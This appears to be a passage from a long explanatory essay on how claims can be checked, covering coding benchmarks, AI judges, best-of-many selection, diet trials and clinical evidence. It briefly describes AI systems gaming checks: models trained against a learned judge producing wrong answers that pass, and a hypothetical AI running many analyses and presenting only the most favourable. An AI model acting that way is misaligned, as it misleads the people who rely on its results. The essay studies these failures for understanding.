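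Half is probably too high an estimate of the share of passing changes that were wrong, because the maintainers rejected some for poor style. METR measured the share of passing changes that maintainers rejected, which differs from the false-accept rate because it depends on how many bad changes the models wrote.

METR found few false rejects. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one of them. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR counted a failed change as valid only if a maintainer would have adopted it, and didn't concentrate on the problems that models find hardest.

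VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports Datacurve's estimate that SWE-bench Pro accepts wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejects correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, so it has an interest in this result. It also used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct, so its figures depend on the judge's accuracy.

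### Measurements of weather and of new materials

When forecasters disagree, they can soon find out who was right by observing the weather. In July 2024, four days before Hurricane Beryl's final landfall, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts thought Mexico was the most likely location. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, correctly predicted Texas.

One storm is weak evidence that a model is better, since a worse model can be lucky. But weather stations, balloons and satellites provide new observations every day, and forecasting centres score their models against them. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its AI model GraphCast had beaten the European Centre's main physics-based model on about 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. Meteorologists can easily score GraphCast's forecasts even though it contains no equations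 of physics for them to inspect. The European Centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and the US weather agency NOAA introduced AI models in December 2025.

A weather model's average score can hide failures on rare days. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the European Centre's physics-based model still did better than leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A forecaster who looked only at the average score could wrongly conclude that the AI models were better in all weather.

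The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, shows what can happen when a measurement needs interpretation. In November 2023 its creators reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. AI software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software checked what they had made.

That check used X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged. The software compared each measured pattern with one calculated for the compound the lab was trying to make. In these predicted compounds, each metal had its own fixed positions, whereas in many known materials different metals share the same positions at random. The two kinds can produce nearly the same pattern, so the software could mistake a known material for a new one.

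In 2024 Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the claimed successes and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the lab's leaders, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, whose title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

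The critics mainly objected to the interpretation of the measurements, which only specialists could judge. Few people can tell from an X-ray pattern whether two metals share the same positions in a crystal, whereas anyone can see where a hurricane has come ashore. The A-Lab also reported more than two successes a day, faster than crystallographers can examine them carefully. Its failures are uncertain too, because a compound the lab couldn't make might still be made by another route.

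### AI judges

Language models can give a verdict on almost anything in seconds. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist in which several AI models confirm that the facts are accurate, the reasoning is consistent and the main idea is new. He says he'd be more likely to read a blog post that started with one.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can judge difficult proofs. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Human experts then spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with the official solutions for reference. The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

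The team then asked 29 AI judges to mark the same steps. GPT-5's verdicts were right 87% of the time, averaged over correct and wrong steps. Llama 3.3 70B's were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The weak judges failed mostly by passing nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were always equal but had shown it for only one value. A fairly strong judge, Seed-OSS-36B, passed this step without comment.

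All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. The judges that caught the most errors were roughly the ones best at solving hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum ability to solve problems itself. How easily a judge catches an error also depends on the strength of the model that made it. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers, were the easiest to catch. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so Gemini was worse at finding its own mistakes than other models' mistakes.

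Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own work. For nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a reason for optimism, because a judge may not have to be as capable as the system it judges. However, a judge that passes every step would get the same score as the writer, since it is right about every correct step and wrong about every incorrect one. To score higher, it only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

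Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model was barely better than using a single verdict, probably because the quick verdicts shared many of the same errors. Letting the model reason for longer before each verdict helped considerably.

Davidson and colleagues, who retrained models on made-up facts, also tested commercial models on real ones. Their questions covered share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time. When asked about a proposed score, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If each asks the model to confirm their score, it accepts only Alice's in 70% of cases and only Bob's in 2.4%. In the rest, it accepts both or neither.

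The model judged well on subjects that people had written a lot about. It never became fully reliable for any year on lottery numbers, which get little lasting attention. Longer reasoning made no real difference to its overall accuracy. This is discouraging for claims that contradict the experts, because most of an AI judge's training text will support the experts.

The table applies these error rates to the earlier example, in which 5% of dissenting claims are true. For proof steps, Pandit and colleagues published two kinds of average of the judges' accuracy on correct and wrong steps, and the separate rates can be calculated from these averages. For tests, the table treats Datacurve's percentages as false-accept and false-reject rates.

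| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Probability that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE's tests | 99% | 0.3% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro's tests | 76% | 8.5% | 32% |
| GPT 5.4 on basketball scores | 80% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on proof steps | 88% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on proof steps | 97% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 on proof steps | 98% | 86% | 6% |

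Nobody measured these rates on dissenting claims, so the last column is only an illustration. It shows that a dissenting claim can still be probably false after a judge with a respectable benchmark score approves it. GPT-4.1's approval would raise the probability that the claim is true only from 5% to 6%.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

People also use checks to pick one answer from many. A programmer might ask an AI system for a hundred versions of a program and keep the one with the highest score.

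Suppose that the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 candidates then has a quality of about 75 on average, and a perfect check would find it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how well an imperfect check does if its scores follow a bell curve too and have a correlation ρ with true quality:

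expected gain = ρ × expected gain from a perfect check.

With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen candidate has a quality of about 62.5, which is 12.5 points above the average candidate instead of 25.

To see why, measure both the score s and the true quality q in standard deviations from their averages. Then

q = ρs + e,

where e is the part of the quality that the score doesn't reflect. Picking the candidate with the highest s does nothing to raise e, which is still zero on average. The expected quality is therefore ρ times the top score. The winner is usually better than average, but it is also usually a candidate that the check has overrated.

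Generating more candidates can make up for a poor check, but it takes many more. If a check's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the candidates' true quality, it needs nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect check achieves with 10.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three models each wrote one solution to every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and on average 76.1% of these passed the tests. An AI judge that always picked a passing solution when there was one would have solved 84.4% of the problems. The actual judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked a passing solution for 78.2%, which is about a quarter of the possible gain over the average.

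In their own experiments, Reddy and Karmakar found that a single correlation often predicts poorly how much a check helps in choosing among candidates. One check with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 32% of a perfect check's value when choosing from 4,096 programs. Some AI judges with a correlation of only 0.12 delivered 74% of that value when choosing from 32 candidates. The correlation is a poor guide because it is measured across all the candidates, while the choice depends on how well the check ranks the few at the top.

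Checking more candidates can even make the result worse. In another of their experiments, the task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into the right outputs. One check ran each program. The other, trained on 1,000 examples, predicted success from the instructions a program contained, without running it. A randomly chosen program got about 8% of the outputs right. Choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised this to 83%. With the learned check, results improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell to 10% at 2,048, although the scores it gave the chosen programs kept rising. A larger search turns up more of the rare programs that the check badly overrates. When Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment with a much larger range of possible programs, the results levelled off instead of falling.

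Picking the highest score out of enough attempts produced these programs, even though no system was trying to fool the check.

### Training against the check

A check can be reliable for choosing among a system's existing answers but unreliable for training the system, because training changes which answers it produces. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are right and pass a check, 1% are wrong and pass, and 89% are wrong and fail. Someone who keeps only the passing answers gets a right one 10 times out of 11. Training on the check rewards both kinds of passing answer equally. If the wrong kind is easier to learn, the system may end up producing only wrong answers that pass.

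Reddy and Karmakar trained a model to write programs that a fixed, learned judge scored highly. The judge's scores rose, but the programs' actual performance fell by 90%. When they kept updating the judge with the results of running a tenth of the programs, final performance was six times as high as with the fixed judge.

AI judges of writing have a similar problem. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories, with an AI judge scoring them against a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the stories were not consistently better than the original model's. The team then had the judge compare two stories at a time and added a new criterion every 100 training steps, so that the model couldn't rely on one way of getting high scores. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5%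 of the time. Readers could confirm this improvement by choosing the story they liked better, but they couldn't confirm a claim about diet that way.

Even a measurement that everybody accepts can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns and none on the other, with each town equally likely to get it. A forecast that names one town is either perfect or wrong by 20 millimetres in both places, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 millimetres for both towns always has a squared error of 100, so it scores better, although it describes weather that can't happen. GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, which is why its forecasts become blurred several days ahead. Newer AI models avoid much of the blurring by producing many separate forecasts, each describing weather that could occur.

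### Whether AI judges extend checking

An AI judge's verdict is itself a claim by an AI system, so people need a reason to believe it. They have a good reason when the judge locates a specific mistake. If a judge had pointed out that Gemini's two expressions were equal at only one value, a reader could have checked this by trying a second value. In such cases, an AI judge lets people confirm mistakes they would never have found themselves.

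An AI judge's approval gives people nothing similar to check and, unlike an interactive proof, puts no limit on the chance that a false claim passes. They have to rely on the judge's track record.

Researchers usually build that record by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of experts, but this can't show how well the judge handles dissent. A judge that always sided with the experts would have a perfect record and would reject every true claim that contradicts them. Testing whether a judge can recognise correct dissent requires cases in which the experts were wrong and something other than a change of opinion showed it. The unit distance disproof is one. Researchers could mix it with false disproofs of similar length and style, and see which ones a model trained before May 2026 accepts. Few such cases exist so far, and most are in mathematics.

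Asking several judges, as in Cunningham's checklist, helps less than it seems to. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on questions about share prices. Both were more than 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Real outcomes provide a better record of an AI judge's accuracy. If a judge had rated thousands of weather forecasts in advance, forecasters could compare its ratings with the weather and learn how far to trust it, even if nobody understood how it reached them. In such fields, AI judges can check claims that no person could assess. On diets, where such a record would take decades to compile, people would have no more reason to trust the judge than to trust the system that made the claim.

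## Nutrition: why testing a diet claim can cost more than making it

Suppose an AI system contradicts official dietary advice by telling people in their sixties to give up dairy, and claims that this would cut their death rate by 10%. A trial to test this claim would have to follow tens of thousands of people for years.

### How large the trial has to be

In the simplest trial, researchers randomly choose half of the participants, ask them to give up dairy, and count the deaths in both halves. They calculate a *hazard ratio*, the death rate in the dairy-free group divided by the death rate in the other group. The true ratio is 0.9 if the AI system is right and 1 if dairy makes no difference.

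The measured ratio will differ from the true one by chance. If D people die, about half of them in each group, the natural logarithm of the measured ratio has a standard error of about 2/√D. Researchers usually set two requirements:

- If the diet has no effect, the trial should report one only 5% of the time. The logarithm therefore has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero before they call the result significant.
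- If the effect is real, the trial should detect it 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% *power*. For this, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold.

So ln 0.9 has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which gives

D = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.9)² ≈ 2,800 deaths.

If about 1% of the participants die each year, this takes about 300,000 person-years, for example, 30,000 people followed for ten years. The table gives the numbers for other effects, assuming 1% of the people on their usual diet die each year.

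| True cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 250 | 29,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 2,800 | 300,000 |
| 5% | 11,900 | 1.2 million |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of deaths needed to detect it, so poor adherence means a much larger or longer trial. If giving up dairy cuts deaths by 10% but half of the people assigned to give it up keep drinking milk, the trial will measure a cut of about 5% and need more than four times as many deaths. Researchers would need fewer person-years if they recruited people who are already ill, since more of them die each year, but the result might not apply to anyone else.

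An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a diet that added four years to the average life would have to cut the death rate by nearly 30%. Detecting a cut that large would take a much smaller trial than detecting a 10% cut, which would add little more than one year.

Even a successful trial might not settle whether a diet works. A diet with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial. If 5% of a system's dissenting claims are true, as in the earlier examples, and the rest concern diets that do nothing, a claim that passes such a trial is about 63% likely to be true. A second trial of the same size would raise this to 98% if it also succeeded.

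### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of older women's health, tested a low-fat diet on 48,835 women aged 50 to 79 between 1993 and 2005. Prentice, Caan and colleagues (2006), in *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer*, report that 373,092 women started screening. Of those who joined the trial, 40% entered a programme to cut fat to 20% of their calories and eat more vegetables, fruit and grains. They attended 18 group sessions in the first year and one every three months after that. The researchers didn't ask the other 60% to change what they ate.

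After an average of 8.1 years, 950 women in the diet group and 1,454 in the larger comparison group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.07. That interval just excludes a 10% cut in deaths from the advice, but not a 5% cut or a 5% rise. The women were fairly healthy, so the trial recorded only 2,404 deaths in nearly 400,000 person-years, or about 0.6% of the women each year.

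The trial was designed mainly to test whether the diet prevented cancer. The planners had expected 14% fewer cases of breast cancer in the diet group. There were 9% fewer, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 1% more, so the result narrowly missed significance. The women also changed their diets less than planned. The planners had assumed that the share of calories from fat would be 13 percentage points lower in the diet group after one year and 11 points lower after nine. The actual difference was 10.7 points after one year and 8.1 after six.

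The planners had assumed that the benefit would be proportional to the change in fat intake. On that assumption, the diet the women actually ate should have prevented roughly 10% of cases, which is close to what happened. But the result is also compatible with no effect, so the trial didn't settle the disagreement over low-fat diets, even after eight years and with nearly 50,000 participants.

Looking only at women who stuck with the programme doesn't solve this. Prentice and colleagues estimated that these women had 15% fewer cases, but the interval again included no effect. Taking part meant attending sessions and annual visits, and by the ninth year only 19% of the diet group still did so to the required standard. Randomisation made the two original groups comparable, but women who keep attending for nine years probably differ from those who stop, so the estimate depends on a statistical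 model to correct for the difference.

Longer follow-up has added results without settling the argument. *Long-Term Randomized Controlled Trials of Diet Intervention Reports*, a systematic review, reports that after 19.6 years significantly fewer women in the diet group had died of breast cancer (p = 0.02). When researchers test many outcomes at several dates, a few are likely to reach p = 0.02 by chance. According to the American Society for Nutrition, the diet did not significantly reduce new cases of breast cancer, colorectal cancer or heart disease over the long term, but it had some other important benefits. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes the physician Nanette Santoro, who was happy that the trial had given her "one less thing to worry about".

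### Why cheaper evidence settles less

Most evidence about diet and death comes from *cohort studies*, in which researchers ask people what they eat and follow them for years without trying to change their diets. Such a study costs much less than running group sessions for 20,000 people. But people who eat differently also tend to live differently, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

*Red and Processed Meat and Mortality in a Low Meat Intake Population* reports, for example, that people who ate the most unprocessed red meat were more likely to smoke and drink than people who ate none. They also had less education, exercised less and ate fewer vegetables, fruits and whole grains. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, those who ate the most still had an 18% higher death rate. Some of that may be due to meat and some to differences that nobody measured well.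 An unmeasured difference that changes the death rate by only 10% would be enough to create or hide the whole effect that the AI system claims for giving up dairy.

People also report their diets inaccurately, and trying to correct for this can greatly strengthen or weaken the evidence against red meat. In the same study, the correction raised the 18% to 51%. In *Meat consumption and mortality*, a study of 448,568 Europeans, people who ate at least 160 grams of red meat a day had a 14% higher death rate than people who ate 10 to 20 grams. After the correction, the link with red meat was no longer statistically significant, though the link with processed meat was.

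The health effect of giving up steak probably depends on whether people replace it with lentils or crisps, and may also depend on how much meat they ate before. *Replacing red and processed meat with lean or fatty fish* followed 83,304 Norwegian women for a median of 21 years and found the lowest death rate at about 30 grams of processed meat a day, not at zero. The researchers therefore analysed women who ate more than that separately from women who ate less. The claim about dairy likewise depends on how much people drank before and what they replace it with.

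Trials can be much shorter if they measure something that changes quickly, such as weight or cholesterol, instead of waiting for deaths. But early changes may not last. After one year of the Women's Health Initiative trial, the diet group had lost 2.2 kilograms more than the comparison group, but after six years the difference was 0.8 kilograms, so a one-year trial would have overstated the diet's lasting effect on weight. LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, fell by about 3% relative to the comparison group, but there was no significant difference in heart disease. This doesn't show that cholesterol is unimportant, because a 3% fall might be too small to have a visible effect.

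The same data can give different answers depending on how researchers analyse it. In 2024 Zeraatkar and colleagues collected 70 methods that researchers had used to study unprocessed red meat and mortality. The methods differed, for example, in which other habits they adjusted for. The team combined these choices into 1,208 reasonable analyses and ran all of them on one American health survey with 10,661 participants, a technique called *specification curve analysis*. According to MDedge's *Is Red Meat Healthy?*, the hazard ratios ranged from 0.51 to 1.75, with a median of 0.94. A ratio of 0.51 would mean that meat eaters die at about half the rate of others. Only 48 analyses were statistically significant, and in 40 of those, eating meat was associated with lower mortality.

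Zeraatkar points out that 48 out of 1,208, or 4%, is about what we'd expect if red meat had no effect on lifespan. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the analyses used the same people and so aren't 1,208 separate tests. The survey was also too small to detect a modest effect. Detecting a 10% difference would require 2,800 deaths, which is more than a quarter of its participants.

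The wide range of answers is more worrying, because an AI system could run 1,208 analyses in an afternoon and present only the one that best supported its claim. A reader with the data and code could confirm every calculation in that analysis and still be misled, because the other 1,207 would be missing. Asking the system to choose its method before seeing the data would help, but results from most of the large cohorts have already been published, and the system may have learned them in training.

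### How often cohort studies and trials agree

Defenders of cohort studies reply that trials of the same question usually give similar answers. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials* (2021) tested this on 97 pairs of trial and cohort results about diet and disease. For each pair with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether people developed a disease, the researchers divided the risk ratio from the trials by the one from the cohort studies. Perfect agreement would give 1. The average was 1.09 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.14).

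Most of the disagreement came from pairs in which the trial and the cohort study tested different things. For example, a trial might give people a vitamin supplement while the cohort study compared people with high and low levels of the vitamin in their bodies. When both looked at the same type of intake, their estimates were similar.

Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched studies more closely by pairing each individual trial with the cohort study that had the most similar participants, diets and outcomes. Across 54 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, the average ratio between their results was 1.00, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.10. For example, both kinds of study linked a Mediterranean diet to less type 2 diabetes, and neither found that vitamin D affected breast cancer.

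This is a good answer to anyone who thinks cohort studies are worthless, but it helps less with a particular claim, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Stadelmaier and colleagues also calculated that the ratio for a new pair would probably fall between 0.64 and 1.56. So if a cohort study found that people who avoid dairy have a 10% lower death rate, a matching trial might find anything from a 42% cut to a 40% rise. The trial and the cohort study pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs, although direction means little when an effect is close to zero.

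The pairs also weren't typical of the claims people argue about. Of the 64 pairs in the study, 40 were about vitamins and other nutrients, and only four measured deaths from all causes. Vitamins are easier to test than foods like cheese, because researchers can give half the participants an identical-looking placebo pill but can't give people a placebo for cheese for ten years. The agreement between trials and cohort studies is therefore best documented where trials are easiest to run, and anyone judging the claim about dairy has to assume that this agreement extends to harder cases.

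### Diet claims that people could check

Some claims about nutrition can be checked. In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, tested six remedies on 12 sailors with scurvy, giving each remedy to two men. The two who ate oranges and lemons improved so quickly that one was fit for duty after six days.

Pellagra is a closer parallel to an AI contradicting the experts. In the 1910s many American doctors believed that this disease, which causes rashes, diarrhoea and dementia, was infectious. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service thought the cause was a poor diet. In 1915 he put eleven healthy volunteers at a Mississippi prison on a diet based largely on maize, and six of them had symptoms of pellagra within about six months. He had tested his explanation with a small trial, although some doctors went on disputing it for years.

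Lind and Goldberger could use small groups because they were looking at large effects that appeared within days or months. Scurvy rarely clears up in a week by itself, so two recoveries were some evidence that the treatment worked. Two people who gave up dairy and lived to 90 would be almost no evidence that avoiding dairy lengthens life.

In a modern example, Kevin Hall and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested whether people eat more when their food is ultra-processed, which roughly means industrially made from ingredients that home cooks don't use. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* describes how 20 adults lived in a research unit and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets had the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Staff served people twice as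 much food as they were likely to need, let them eat as much as they wanted, and weighed what was left.

*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost 0.9 on the other. The difference in calories was nearly five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation even with only 20 people. Adherence was hardly a problem because the participants couldn't leave to buy other food. Each person tried both diets, so the researchers could compare the same person's results on each.

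The trial doesn't show what happens over years. If people kept gaining 0.9 kilograms every two weeks, they would gain 23 kilograms a year, which is hard to believe. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* also warns against extrapolating from such a short trial to long-term weight.

A later British trial, UPDATE, tested the idea for longer. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that 55 overweight or obese people spent eight weeks on each kind of diet, both of which followed official British nutrition advice. People lost 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. This supports Hall's finding that the less processed diet is better for losing weight. But people lost weight on ultra-processed food too, so Hall's result doesn't mean that everyone who eats it gains weight.

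Researchers still disagree about why Hall's participants ate so differently. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyses his data and argues that "human nutritional intelligence", an ability to choose foods that meet the body's needs, played a role. But if an AI system had predicted the extra 500 calories when most nutrition researchers expected no difference, a month-long trial with 20 volunteers would have been enough to show that it was right.

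### When official advice and expert opinion differ

The US government published new dietary guidelines on 7 January 2026. The New Lede's *RFK’s new dietary guidelines win applause, spark criticism* lists the main changes. The previous edition advised people to eat less red meat, while the new one recommends it as a source of protein. The new guidelines also recommend full-fat over low-fat dairy products, and 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight, up from 0.8.

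Experts reacted very differently to the new dietary guidelines. Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026) quotes the president of the American Medical Association, who welcomed the warnings about sugar and salt. It also quotes Neal Barnard of the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, who said the guidelines had wrongly condemned highly processed foods and exonerated meat and dairy. In Fox News' *How much red meat is too much?*, the metabolic health researcher Nick Norwitz defends full-fat dairy because people who eat it tend to have lower rates of diabetes. The dietitian Sherry Coleman Collins defends the limit on saturated fat because eating more of it raises LDL cholesterol. Norwitz's evidence could be confounded, and Collins's argument relies partly on LDL cholesterol as a marker. Neither can point to a trial that settles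 the effect on lifespan.

The government's own reviewers also disagreed. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Nutrition group backs new dietary guidelines but is concerned about the process*, an independent advisory committee had found strong evidence that eating less saturated fat lowers the risk of cardiovascular disease. The government then added a second scientific review instead of relying mainly on the committee's report. Loma Linda University reports that committee member Deirdre Tobias told reporters the new priority for animal protein was the biggest departure from the science.

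Reviews from outside the dispute are also inconclusive on red meat. *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* puts the lowest-risk intake at zero, but with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 200 grams a day, which ranges from no red meat to a large steak daily. *Meat and meat products*, a review for the Nordic countries' nutrition advice, rates the evidence that red meat raises mortality as limited and only suggestive.

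One complaint about the guidelines is that their advice on what to eat conflicts with their own limit on saturated fat. They still say that saturated fat should provide no more than 10% of calories, or about 22 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost nothing for meat or cheese. A commentator in Fortune (2026) worked out a typical day's menu from the advice and found that it went well above the limit. If an AI system had pointed out this conflict, anyone could have confirmed it from food labels. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether the guidelines are wrong about the limit or about the butter.

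Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) describes how the government's own website sends people with questions about nutrition to the AI chatbot. Some of Grok's answers soon conflicted with the new guidelines, according to a Wired report carried by UWM (2026). IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* (2026) reports that when someone asked whether good research supported the new food pyramid, Grok replied that many nutrition scientists and organisations had raised concerns about the evidence.

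These reports come from people trying out Grok, so they don't show how often it departs from the guidelines. Many experts had made the same criticisms, so it also wasn't clearly dissenting from them. Its answer was mostly about what scientists think, which a reader can check in a few minutes. For example, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *What do dietitians think of new US dietary guidelines?* reports that the American Heart Association had criticised the emphasis on red meat. If Grok had instead said that following the guidelines would raise the death rate by 10%, a reader could have found experts on both sides but no trial large enough to show which was right.

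## Clinical practice: when a good outcome does not show that the advice was right

Doctors usually learn how a patient fared much sooner than nutrition researchers learn whether a diet prolongs life. But if a patient follows an AI system's advice instead of her doctors' and recovers within a month, her recovery does not show that the system was right, because she might have recovered just as well on the treatment her doctors wanted.

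### Three kinds of medical claim

Suppose Anna, who is 55, has a painful knee. An AI system could contradict her doctors about:

- the diagnosis, by saying that she has torn her meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, when they think she hasn't;
- a general rule, by saying that people with arthritis and a torn meniscus do as well with physiotherapy as with surgery;
- the choice for Anna, by saying that she will recover with physiotherapy but not with surgery.

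The diagnosis is the easiest of these to check. A surgeon can check for a torn meniscus by putting a small camera into the joint. If the disagreement is about cancer, a pathologist can examine a tissue sample, though some samples are hard to read. In 2015 Joann Elmore and colleagues showed breast biopsies to 115 American pathologists. Their diagnoses matched an expert panel's in 96% of cases of invasive cancer but only 48% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer). If an AI system disagreed with a pathologist about atypia, a second pathologist might not settle which was right.

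To check the general rule, researchers need a randomised trial. The METEOR trial tested the rule about knees. It found no significant difference in physical function after six months between patients assigned to surgery for a torn meniscus and patients who started with physiotherapy. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that more than 465,000 Americans a year had this surgery.

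A trial compares groups, so it can't show which treatment would have been better for Anna.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose Anna follows the system's advice, does the physiotherapy and recovers. She might have recovered after surgery too, or only with physiotherapy. Her doctors can't tell which, because they can't see how the same knee would have done after surgery.

Even a perfect trial would not settle this. In an invented example, 80% of patients recover with physiotherapy and 70% with surgery. The table shows two very different populations that would both produce these rates.

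| Patients who would recover | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| With either treatment | 70% | 50% |
| Only with physiotherapy | 10% | 30% |
| Only with surgery | 0% | 20% |
| With neither | 20% | 0% |

In population A, physiotherapy is at least as good as surgery for everyone. In population B, a fifth of patients need surgery, so the system's advice would be wrong for them even though it is right on average. A bigger trial would measure the 80% and the 70% more precisely, but it couldn't distinguish A from B, because each participant gets only one of the treatments.

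Of every 80 patients who recover with physiotherapy, 10 in population A and 30 in population B would not have recovered with surgery. So if Anna is a typical patient and recovers, the probability that the advice made the difference is between 12.5% and 37.5%. If she doesn't recover, surgery would certainly have failed too in population A and certainly have worked in population B.

Researchers can narrow the range by studying patients who resemble Anna more closely. But if some of those patients recover and others don't, the researchers still can't be sure what the other treatment would have done for her.

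### Credence goods

Economists call services like this *credence goods*, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The buyer of a credence good can't judge its value even after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such goods with clothes, which people can inspect before they buy, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

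*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix. Afterwards this patient feels as well as one who needed the operation. Bad outcomes can also mislead people, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may later start to hurt.

A pathologist can check a diagnosis of appendicitis by examining the removed appendix for inflammation, even though the patient can't. But an inflamed appendix doesn't prove that the patient needed surgery, because antibiotics alone clear up many cases.

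Economists mostly study credence goods because sellers can exploit the buyer's ignorance. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) ask when experts have an incentive to exploit it and which institutions prevent them. An AI system may have nothing to gain from recommending an unnecessary operation, but its users still can't tell whether they needed the operation.

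An honest adviser also has trouble learning from its own results. Suppose a system recommends antibiotics for every cold, and its developers train it on whether patients feel better two weeks later. Nearly all of them will, because colds go away by themselves, so the system will have an excellent track record and the training will reinforce advice that does nothing for the cold. A record of recoveries is a poor reason to trust a medical adviser unless somebody compares it with the outcomes of similar patients who got different advice.

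### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

Doctors often judge a treatment by a marker, something they can measure long before the outcome that matters. In the 1980s they knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that doctors often treated these beats with drugs. It seemed plausible that suppressing the beats would save lives.

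The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with three drugs. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients first took a drug openly, and only those who responded to it were then randomised to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The third drug, moricizine, also led to excess deaths, and that part of the trial ended early, in August 1991.

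The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in the patients who entered the randomised part of the trial. A doctor looking at one of their heart traces would have concluded that the treatment was working, even if it was about to kill the patient.

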